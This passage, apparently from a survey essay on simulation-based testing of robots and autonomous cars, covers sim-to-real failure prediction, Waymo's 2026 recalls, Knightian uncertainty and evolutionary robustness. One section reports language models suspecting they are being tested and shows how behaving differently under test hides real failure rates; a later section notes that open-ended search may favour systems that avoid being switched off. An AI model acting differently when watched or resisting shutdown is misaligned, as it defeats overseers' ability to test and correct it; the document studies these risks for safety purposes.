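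*LocoManiLab* (2026) comes closer, with three tasks that a Unitree G1 humanoid performs both in simulation and in reality. However, it trains separate controllers for the two settings, one on simulated demonstrations and one on demonstrations by a person operating the real robot. It therefore tests whether a training method that works in simulation also works in reality, not whether a particular controller transfers. Its developers also warn against comparing the success rates directly, because the scenes and success criteria differ.

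Unexpected problems still appear on the robot. When *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran its final controller on a real G1, the robot's ankles were far too stiff. *HuMBLE* then added rough ground to the simulator as a new setting in θ, which exposed the controller to many more ankle angles and impacts. It introduced the rough ground only halfway through the first stage of training, to keep the natural style of movement that the controller had learned from recordings of people.

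The controllers from Wu and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues and *CTBC* all come from reinforcement learning. For walking and balancing, researchers now use gradient-based reinforcement learning where experiments in the 1990s and early 2010s used evolution. When a single controller has a fixed layout and receives a score at every step, evolution's advantages rarely make up for the extra trials it needs.

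Reinforcement learning also optimises a controller in an imperfect simulator, so it still faces the reality gap, and its users rely on remedies derived from those that evolutionary roboticists developed. Hasselmann and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would have done better than evolution on the swarm tasks. Evolution is still useful for producing a large collection of different gaits, as in Cully and colleagues' archive, or for searches that have to change the structure of a program or a robot's body.

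## Whether failures found in simulation predict failures in use

Even when a controller transfers well to hardware, its simulated tests may not predict where it will fail. Some failures in the simulator would not happen in the real world, and engineers may waste time repairing these false alarms. Other failures happen in the real world even though the controller passed the simulated test. These missed failures are more dangerous because nobody knows there is anything to repair.

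### Counting false alarms and missed failures

Suppose engineers put the robot dog through 1,000 situations in the simulator and then set up the same 1,000 on a real course. Here are made-up results:

| | Fails on the course | Passes on the course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Passes in the simulator | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 simulated failures, 20 (40%) are false alarms, and the simulator misses 10 of the 40 real failures (25%). The simulator and the course still agree in 970 of 1,000 situations (97%), because most tests pass in both. A simulator in which the robot never fell would predict none of the real failures but would agree with the course 96% of the time.

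The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because engineers only have to repeat the 50 simulated failures on the course. To find the missed failures, they have to repeat simulated passes, nearly all of which will pass again. A random sample of 50 of the 950 passes would contain no real failures about 58% of the time, and engineers could then conclude that the simulator misses nothing.

The table also covers only situations that engineers can set up in both places. It leaves out the coil of fencing wire, so the true share of missed failures is higher than 25%.

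### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real car

Small model cars make it affordable to compare simulated tests with physical ones. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested a small physical self-driving car and a detailed digital copy of it. Some test results from the copy carried over to the car, but others did not.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that monitor a car's interior by camera. These systems use a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. The testing tool, ISU-Test, renders artificial car interiors and uses a genetic algorithm to vary the driver, the lighting and the objects. A scene counts as a failure if any of the model's answers about it is wrong. For ISU-Flash, a prototype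 from BMW, 62% of the scenes produced by the search were failures, compared with 30% of random scenes.

The researchers then rebuilt 53 of the rendered scenes in a real car, choosing at random from both passes and failures. Three people played the drivers, and a doll played the baby. Three other people who had not worked on the tool judged that every reconstruction matched its rendering. ISU-Flash answered questions about 12 features, such as the driver's expression or the position of a suitcase, for both versions of each scene. In 89% of the comparisons, its two answers were either both right or both wrong.

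Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely carry over to the real car. The 89% agreement doesn't establish this because, like the 97% in the made-up table, it counts matching correct answers as well as matching errors. If 10% of the answers about rendered scenes were wrong, none of these errors recurred in the real car, and no new ones appeared, every simulated failure would be a false alarm, but the agreement would still be 90%.

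The figure also counts individual answers, but one wrong answer is enough to fail a test. If the disagreements were spread evenly and independently over the 12 features, only about a quarter of the scenes would agree on all of them. The disagreements were spread unevenly, which leaves more scenes in full agreement. Answers about the driver's sex, expression and phone differed in only about 2% of cases. ISU-Flash often made mistakes about suitcases on the back seat, which the front seats partly hide, and about seat belts worn over a black shirt. Some of the disagreement may also be unrelated to the rendering, since the system's answers were only a little over 90% consistent when it saw the same image repeatedly. To reduce this effect, the researchers used the majority answer from three attempts.

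They also processed the renderings to look more like photographs from the real car, which raised agreement by 2.6%. Tests on renderings that are too clear can miss real failures, and they suggest the processing helped because objects that are hard to make out in a real photograph became hard to make out in the rendering too.

### Choosing which tests to repeat on the real system

Engineers want to use their few physical tests on situations likely to cause failure, but repeating only the simulator's failures would never reveal failures the simulator missed. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the physical tests done so far to estimate how far to trust the simulator, and corrects the simulator's predictions accordingly.

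To estimate the risk in a situation x, their method looks at similar situations. A surrogate trained on the real tests predicts the real system's risk in n of them. The simulator gives its own risk for the same n and for k others. The estimate is

μ(x) = ȳ + β · (s̄ₖ − s̄ₙ)

Here ȳ is the average prediction for the real system, and s̄ₙ and s̄ₖ are the simulator's averages over the two groups. The weight β is high if the two systems' risks rise and fall together, and zero if they are unrelated. Suppose the surrogate's average is 0.4, while the simulator's averages are 0.3 for the same situations and 0.5 for the others. The surrogate's situations then seem unusually easy, so with β = 0.5 the method raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5.

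How much the simulator helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two systems. The correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction

ρ² · k / (n + k)

With many extra simulated runs, this is about 25% for a correlation of 0.5 but only 2% for a correlation of 0.15. Parashar and colleagues found roughly these correlations in two of their four tasks.

The first task was to detect vehicles in real street images, paired with synthetic copies of the same streets. Using the synthetic copies raised the share of chosen tests that exposed a failure from 14% to 24% for the same number of samples. The second task tested a driving program in a simulator where its decisions affect what happens next. The substitute, which took less computation, was a replay of recorded traffic, and it correlated poorly with the full simulation in the situations that led to failure. Choosing tests without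 the replay exposed failures in 35% of tests, compared with 32% when the replay was used, but the failures were less varied.

Only one task used a physical robot, a Unitree Go2. Each test set a target forward, sideways and turning speed, and counted as a failure if the robot's average error was too large. After 10 random tests, the method chose 20 more. About 60% of its tests exposed failures, compared with 50% for a competing method. About 20% exposed severe failures, while the competing method found none. With only two repetitions, the difference in overall failure rate could easily be due to chance.

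This experiment can't measure how well simulated failures predict real ones, because the simulated and real robots ran different controllers. Either the simulator or the controller could have caused any difference in their results. Physical tests can produce false alarms too. A wall of cardboard boxes surrounded the real test area, and when the robot came close to it at high commanded speeds, its obstacle avoidance stopped it. The test recorded this as a failure to reach the commanded speed, but the robot might have passed on an open field.

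### What engineers at a robot company reported

ANYbotics, a Swiss company, makes four-legged robots that inspect industrial plants. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's engineers used Surrealist, an evolutionary test generator originally developed for drones. Surrealist starts with a simple scene, such as two boxes with a gap between them, and moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to make the robot pass as close to them as possible.

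In a pilot study, Surrealist generated 429 simulated tests against an experimental navigation program, which reached its goal in 40% of them. The program had particular trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. Sometimes it went too close to an obstacle and triggered a safety stop, and sometimes it did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time. A second program succeeded in 71% of the same tests and in 68% of new tests that Surrealist generated against it. All these results come from the simulator.

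The company then used Surrealist for six months on its own software. The results are confidential, so the published evidence from this period is mainly a survey of eight engineers. All eight rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Half were not concerned about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half were slightly concerned. One wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist."

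That remark is hard to reconcile with another part of the study. During field tests of the company's current software, engineers first found two new types of failure on a real robot. The team then asked Khatiri, the tool's lead developer, to generate simulated tests that targeted them. The engineer who made the remark may have been thinking of later experience or of a narrower range of failures. Readers cannot calculate a rate of missed failures, because the total number of real failures is confidential.

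The survey is weak evidence in other ways. Only three of the eight engineers had used the tool themselves. The others knew it from presentations and discussions, and all of them watched a 14-minute video about the project before they answered. Their opinions are still informative, since seven had more than three years of experience in robotics and they had seen how the company's robots behaved. But a high rating for realism doesn't measure how many simulated failures recurred on hardware.

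The engineers' comments are more useful than their ratings. They noted that real obstacles are rarely as regular as boxes and cylinders, that the simulator lacked moving obstacles, and that its sensor readings were too clean. They trusted the simulator more to find errors in route planning than in perception. This seems reasonable, because whether a robot fits through a gap depends mostly on geometry, which a simulator can represent accurately. Several wanted to keep testing on real robots, and the company's procedure includes tests at its facilities and at customers' sites before a release.

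Engineers can learn why simulated testing missed a failure in the field, such as the two above, by trying to reproduce it in the simulator. If they can, the simulator was able to represent the conditions, but the search either didn't try them or didn't score them as dangerous. More or better search might then find similar cases. If they can't, more search won't help because the simulator lacks something needed to produce the failure.

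### Simulators that learn from video

Developers can make a simulator cover more of the real world by training a world model on recordings instead of programming each object and effect. DREAMTEST used a small model of this kind to choose tests. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, presented a far larger one in February 2026.

The Waymo World Model can start from a recorded drive or an invented scene. Given the car's movements, it generates the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser light) that would follow. Waymo's driving software reacts to these artificial readings, and the cycle repeats. In the notation of the first section, a neural network takes the place of f in s′ = f(s, a, θ). Engineers can set θ by arranging the road and the other vehicles, or by describing the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words.

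The network is based on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to also produce lidar readings for Waymo's sensors. Because the videos cover far more than Waymo's cars have encountered, the model can generate scenes missing from the company's own records. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

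Engineers would have to program an elephant into a conventional simulator, so this extends what they can test. But the images can look realistic even if the events in them are wrong. Videos of floods contain much more information about how water looks than about how deep it is or when a particular car will lose its grip. A test can therefore miss a failure because the simulated car drives through the water too easily, or produce a false alarm because the car loses control in a shallow puddle.

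Engineers can check such a model by giving it the first few seconds of a recorded drive and the car's actual movements, then comparing its predictions with the rest of the recording. This works for common situations, but there may be no recording of rare ones, such as the elephant, so the model's accuracy is hardest to measure for the events that are the main reason for using it. Waymo says the simulations are highly realistic and prepare its cars for rare situations before the cars meet them on the road. It gives no figures for how often simulated and real outcomes agree, so outsiders can't estimate either of the two error rates.

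### Waymo's recalls over floods and closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet several times because of failures on public roads. The company owns the cars, so most of these recalls changed software or operating rules and did not require a workshop visit. Two filings with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describe the first two recalls in the table. The figures for the third come from press reports of a later filing.

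| Recall | Vehicles | Reported events | Initial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | 1 | No driving where and when floods are likely on faster roads |
| Freeway work zones, June | 3,871 | 13 | Temporary freeway restrictions, then new software |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving |

The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software, whether or not it failed. Cars that run the same software share its faults, even if only one car has encountered the conditions that expose them.

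The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, which TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The fault was therefore in the decision to continue, not in detecting the water. A simulated test would have exposed this fault only if it counted slow driving into deep water as a failure, however realistic its images of water were.

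The work-zone recall covered more events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

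These 13 events may come from only a few distinct situations. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so seven entries on one day are much weaker evidence of seven separate problems than seven entries at unrelated sites.

Waymo installed new software on all the affected cars by 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. According to Waymo, none caused a collision or an injury. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state cited repeated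 entries into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too.

The June update therefore didn't eliminate this kind of failure. It may have made such failures rarer, but the counts aren't enough to tell. The first 13 events happened within 38 days and the later 11 within 40, but the fleet grew in between, and the filings don't include the distance it drove on freeways. Some of the later events may also have had different causes.

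Waymo had trouble with another repair. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining cars that passed stopped school buses, and that most of these violations happened after Waymo installed an update meant to prevent them. As with the Go programs, fixing known failures can leave related ones in place.

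When Waymo cannot repair a fault quickly, it restricts where its cars drive. This shrinks Θ, defined in the first section as the set of conditions that the controller has to withstand. It can make the service safer without making the controller more robust, provided the company can recognise the excluded conditions in time. Keeping the cars off freeways is simple, but a flash flood may appear on a road where they are still allowed to drive.

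Waymo can simulate elephants and tornadoes, but its cars still failed around floods and roadworks, which are much more familiar hazards. Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributes the closed-lane failures to unusual circumstances. A particular arrangement of cones may well be unusual, but lane closures in general are common.

It is unclear from the recalls whether Waymo had simulated these cases. Its published examples from February include a flooded street, but not a car approaching water on a faster road. There are at least three possibilities, and each would call for a different remedy. Engineers might never have run such a test, in which case they needed a wider search. The car might have passed the test, which would point to an inaccurate simulator or a faulty definition of failure. Or engineers might have seen the car fail and judged the failure too rare or too minor to delay the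 service.

The recalls also don't show how safe Waymo's cars are overall compared with human drivers. They list failures without the distance driven, and people drive into floods and closed lanes too. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure could be correct even though the recalls were necessary, because it counts only serious crashes, and none of the 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision.

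### Language models that suspect a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, whereas a car's software normally has no reason to treat a test differently from a real drive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's November report on that model, which voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models in the company's tests. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (its alignment). Such remarks don't prove that a model acts differently when it suspects a test, but if it does, the effect on test results can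 be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1.2%, while the rate in use is 4.6%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.6%. A search for failures can make the problem worse if it produces contrived situations that are easier to recognise as tests.

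## Whether evolution can prepare a system for what nobody anticipated

In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships. Their ancestors had never lived there, but they spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue from such cases in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that biological evolution produces a kind of robustness that machine learning mostly ignores. This robustness is the ability to succeed, or at least to fail gracefully, in situations nobody could have foreseen.

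### Knight's distinction and an unfamiliar mushroom

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer with records of many thousands of houses can estimate the chance that one will burn down. A cave dweller who had no concept of a computer could not have estimated when someone would invent the graphics processor. Lehman and colleagues extend the term Knightian uncertainty to outcomes that nobody has thought of, such as the robot dog's coil of fencing wire.

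One of their examples is an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by thickness and cap size. A neural network does this by drawing a boundary between the two groups. The boundary puts every possible mushroom on one side or the other, including kinds the network has never seen. If a new species falls on the edible side, the agent eats it. It would do better to leave the mushroom alone, because missing a meal does little harm and a mistake could be fatal.

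Ordinary probabilities can also justify this caution. If death is 10,000 times as bad as a missed meal, the agent should refuse any mushroom with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being deadly, and an unknown species would rarely pass that test. The agent mainly needs to notice that the mushroom is new. Lehman and colleagues point out that an agent also has to choose the right response, which depends on the situation. Leaving a mushroom is safe, but a car that stops for everything unfamiliar on a freeway may cause a crash.

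### Anticipate-and-train or diversify-and-filter

Most machine learning follows what Lehman and colleagues call anticipate-and-train. Developers collect problems, add variations they expect to matter, train one system until it solves them, and release it. Domain randomisation works this way, and so does retraining on the results of a failure search. The alternative, diversify-and-filter, keeps many different solutions in use at once, each in effect a bet about the future. Unpredicted events eliminate some of them, and altered copies of the survivors replace them. Science works similarly when experiments eliminate theories, as do markets when companies fail.

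Lehman and colleagues credit evolution's robustness to four factors. They stress that most evolutionary algorithms don't have all of them.

| Factor | In nature | In a typical evolutionary algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for lasting a long time | Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years and still died out | A score from a short test |
| Constant production of different solutions | Huge reptiles and small mammals lived at the same time | A population that soon converges on similar candidates |
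| Organisms that create new conditions for one another | Trees grew tall, and giraffes evolved to reach the leaves | A simulator that stays the same |
| A search space without fixed limits | Brains, photosynthesis and new ways of learning all evolved | A fixed list of numbers to vary |

Quality-diversity search provides variety, and POET and COvolve change the environment along with the agents. Artificial life researchers hope to build simulated worlds with all four factors, but nobody yet knows how to keep such a world producing new things for long.

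Lehman and colleagues also criticise how reinforcement learning treats time. Its usual goal is to maximise

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and 50 commands per second, a fall 20 seconds from now counts for about 0.004% as much as a fall now, so the controller has almost no reason to avoid it. Evolution has no such cut-off, since a lineage can die out because of a trait that served its ancestors well for millions of years.

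Training a single controller also doesn't reveal the risk of releasing many copies of it. Hundreds of cars with the same software, like Waymo's, may all fail at once in the same rare weather. If a fleet used several driving programs, probably only some of its cars would fail, but engineers would have to test and maintain every program.

### Environments that language models write

Lehman and colleagues suggest that language models could overcome the limits of θ's fixed settings by generating rare but realistic situations and editing the simulator's code to include them, much as COvolve does. In principle this removes the limits, because a programming language can describe anything a computer can simulate.

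When a language model writes the training simulations, the method is limited in practice by which scenarios the model generates and how accurately its code simulates them. A model might well suggest fencing wire, since people have often written about animals caught in it. It can therefore help with conditions that a design team overlooked but other people know about. Its code would still have to make the wire bend and tighten realistically, or what the robot learned might not work on real wire. For conditions that nobody has ever described, the model can only combine and extend what is in its training data. Lehman and colleagues concede that training on imagined scenarios is still anticipate-and-train.

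*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) gives some evidence on how long such a source stays productive. In one experiment, a search kept adapting tasks for language models, with instructions to make each one either harder or completely new. The diversity of the whole collection rose throughout, but by less in each cycle. The researchers interpret this as continued innovation, but the same pattern would appear if the model were slowly exhausting the new tasks it could produce. Someone who draws at random from an urn of 100 balls, each a different colour, and returns each ball will see about 39 colours in the first 50 draws and about 24 new ones in the next 50. A longer run could show whether the growth stops.

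### Can every uncertainty have a probability?

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that economists can treat people as though they assigned a probability to any event they can conceive of. But this doesn't work for events they can't conceive of. Lehman and colleagues quote John Kay and Mervyn King on this point: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel."

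A follower of Friedman could still assign a probability of, say, 2% to "something not on the list". That can justify general precautions, such as carrying spare fuel on an aircraft. But a robot couldn't use it to decide whether to pull, wait or back away when something grips its leg, because the 2% covers situations that require opposite responses.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a set of possible models of the world and need not give each one a probability. It judges an action by its expected value under the least favourable model. Suppose the robot dog comes to a puddle. Walking round it is worth 6, and wading through is worth 10 if the puddle is shallow and 0 if it is deep. An agent that considers a shallow puddle 80% likely will wade, for an expected value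 of 8. If Aryal and colleagues' agent has no basis for the 80%, it compares the worst cases, 0 for wading and 6 for walking round, and walks round. In a small test problem with this kind of uncertainty, it had a lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

This removes the need for probabilities but not for models. A set broad enough to include the wire would probably also include worlds in which every action ends badly. Comparing worst cases would then no longer help to choose between actions.

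An agent can also add to its list of known states as it encounters new ones. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that gives each new state the average value of the states it already knows, then learns from experience. They prove that the agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. They assume that new states are probably no better than the average known one and that the available actions never change. The agent also returns to its starting point after each episode, which it couldn't do after eating a deadly mushroom. If eating mushrooms has had good results on average, an agent following this rule would eat the new species.

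### Models that learn the rules of new games

Larger models might make special methods unnecessary by generalising well enough on their own. In early 2025, Lehman and colleagues cited the ARC puzzles, which test skills a model can't simply have memorised, as a task that language models had failed at until shortly before. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into a simple video game without giving it the rules or the goal. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions, and has to find out what the actions do. To score 100%, it must finish every level at least as efficiently as people who are new to the game.

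*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on the semi-private set of games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a special test setup.

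Some of this progress came from how people ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. With this method, the models scored 99% on the public games.

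These results seriously challenge the view that current methods can't handle unfamiliar tasks, and the models achieved them without diversify-and-filter. But the games are new in a predictable way, since they all use the same kind of grid and all require the model to work out the rules. Mistakes in the games also do no damage. The robot dog gets no warning that today's walk includes a new kind of problem, and its first experiment with the wire may tighten the loop.

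*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes, but does not run, a test using games whose rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly at any point. A chess program might have to continue a game after its rook starts moving like a bishop. In the hardest version, it would have to play poker after seeing only five to ten demonstrations.

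### Survivors, and the price of filtering

Evolution looks better at preparing species for unforeseen conditions than it is, because the species alive today are the survivors. Most species that ever lived have died out, and some of the survivors may have been lucky. People also notice the foreign species that take over a lake, but rarely those that die on arrival.

Suppose 1,000 lineages go through five disasters. A hundred of them are robust and have a 90% chance of surviving each one, while the other 900 have a 50% chance. Afterwards about 59 robust lineages and 28 others remain, and this filtering has raised the average chance of surviving a sixth disaster from 54% to 77%. If all 1,000 had a 50% chance each time, about 31 would survive the five disasters, but they would be no safer in the sixth than the original population. So filtering helps only if solutions differ in some lasting quality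 that also protects them against the next surprise. For example, thick fur may help a species survive several ice ages but not a new disease.

Even in the favourable case, 913 of the 1,000 lineages die out. Lehman and colleagues can answer that evolution as a whole persists, and they think it would probably survive a nuclear war. That is of little use to a car company, because its passengers need each car to be safe and can't wait through many generations of failures.

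Engineers could filter solutions with fewer resources. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different solutions to ordinary problems and then discarding those that fail on unusual test cases, though people or language models would have to anticipate these cases to write them. They also suggest giving language models their training data in the order in which people produced it and letting the models compete over time. Engineers could then test models trained on data up to 2019 on events from 2020, many of which were unforeseen in 2019. Using past events as tests causes no new losses. This works best for text, because a recording can't show how the world would have responded to a different action.

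Cully and colleagues' damaged robot filtered gaits on a small scale by trying out some from its archive. It survived the gaits that failed and lost only a few seconds on each.

### Changing the world after training

Direct tests of these ideas introduce something new after training has ended. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) changed the rules of two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and poker, while the players kept their strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. Thirty strategies played 100 rounds against one another under the normal payoffs and each of 20 altered versions. In poker, ten strategies played 1,000 hands per pair under each of five rule changes, such as swapping the players' cards before they show them.

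Kejriwal and colleagues measured robustness by a strategy's average score against the others after each change, where 0.5 is an even result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores of 27 of the 30 strategies shifted significantly at the 99% level. Always cooperating and always betraying scored from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the payoffs. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, was much steadier. This is probably because copying means it can be betrayed at most once more than it betrays, which keeps its score close to even under almost any payoffs.

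In poker, a player that acted at random had the highest average robustness. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes can't easily disrupt a strategy without a pattern. But the measure uses the score after the change, not the difference between the scores before and after, so it partly rewards players that were already ahead. Before any change, the random player took 76% of the money from one of the more elaborate strategies. The experiment shows that new rules can change how players rank, but it doesn't test whether evolution or diversity helps.

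Hein and Bongard (2026) come closer to testing that in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*. They evolved 100 different simulated creatures made of springs, which learned to move right on flat ground. They then tied creatures together in pairs with springy connectors and trained the connectors to keep each pair moving. They trained some connectors on pairs of identical creatures and others on pairs of different ones. Finally, they tested how the pairs moved in 12 new environments, including ice, sand, wind, gaps and reduced gravity, without further training.

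Single creatures moved almost four body lengths on flat ground but just over two in the new environments. Every type of pair also got worse, but pairs of different creatures with loose connectors did best on average. In groups of up to 20, the advantage of mixed groups over uniform ones grew with group size. Hein and Bongard explain that two different bodies disturb the connector between them in many ways during training. When wind or ice disturbs the pair, the connector's sensor readings are more like ones it has already learned to handle. The recorded readings mostly fit this explanation.

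Part of the advantage may come from general ability, since the same pairs were also the fastest on flat ground. The study supports diversity but not filtering, because the new environments eliminated no candidates. The researchers also programmed the 12 environments themselves, so the environments were new only to the creatures.

*Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* tested a slower kind of preparation.

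In this 2025 paper, researchers evolved a varied set of 100 robot bodies on flat ground, then trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks. On six of the eight, the best of these bodies beat those from a method that produces less variety. The less varied bodies did best on a slope and a simple obstacle course, which resemble flat ground. Variety gave the researchers better starting points for relearning, but a robot already caught in a wire may have no time to relearn.

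### Controlling an open-ended search

A search that keeps producing new kinds of solution may also produce dangerous ones. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between what the designers want, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. As an example, they imagine that biological evolution was meant to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, but the humans it produced follow other motives, such as hunger and sexual desire, and use birth control. The score in an ordinary search usually describes the desired result, but in an open-ended search it is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful, so the designers have less influence over the outcome.

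Selecting for persistence could make this problem worse, because it may favour systems that avoid being switched off. In Ofria's experiment, self-copying programs similarly evolved to get past a test that removed fast copiers.

Biology offers mixed evidence on whether people can steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, the toads failed to solve it and did great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments but report no results from them. One would split a search into several copies partway through and measure how far their results diverge. Another would require MAP-Elites to find good solutions for some cells without ever finding one for any cell on a forbidden list.

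### Safety that evolves along with the system

In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose safe-by-coevolution, an approach they compare to an immune system. Evolution can continue after individuals die, but a single failure of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. They would therefore keep improving one system instead of discarding those that fail. A fast model screens inputs and outputs, and a slower one reasons about difficult cases. In a "safety wind tunnel", an automated attacker looks for weaknesses in both models, and a verifier judges the results. Incidents from real use help train the attacker. If the system crosses a safety limit, it halts, and a recovery procedure rebuilds it using earlier versions that passed their checks.

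Sun and colleagues support the plan with a proof by induction. If the initial system is safe, and every update to a safe system produces another safe system, then the system stays safe forever. The logic is sound, but nearly all the difficulty lies in ensuring that every update preserves safety. If each update independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that 100 updates would all preserve safety would be only about 37%.

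Sun and colleagues report no experiments on R²AI as a whole or on any of its parts. Other researchers have tested something close to the wind tunnel. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, and a new attacker could still beat the final program. Tava's attacker became more successful against a language model even though the model also kept training. Neither experiment included all the layers of R²AI, but both are evidence against assuming that every round leaves the system safe.

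The recovery procedure can undo a harmful update if someone or something notices the failure in time. It helps much less when the failure comes from a change in the world rather than in the software, because earlier versions of the robot dog's controller have never encountered fencing wire either.
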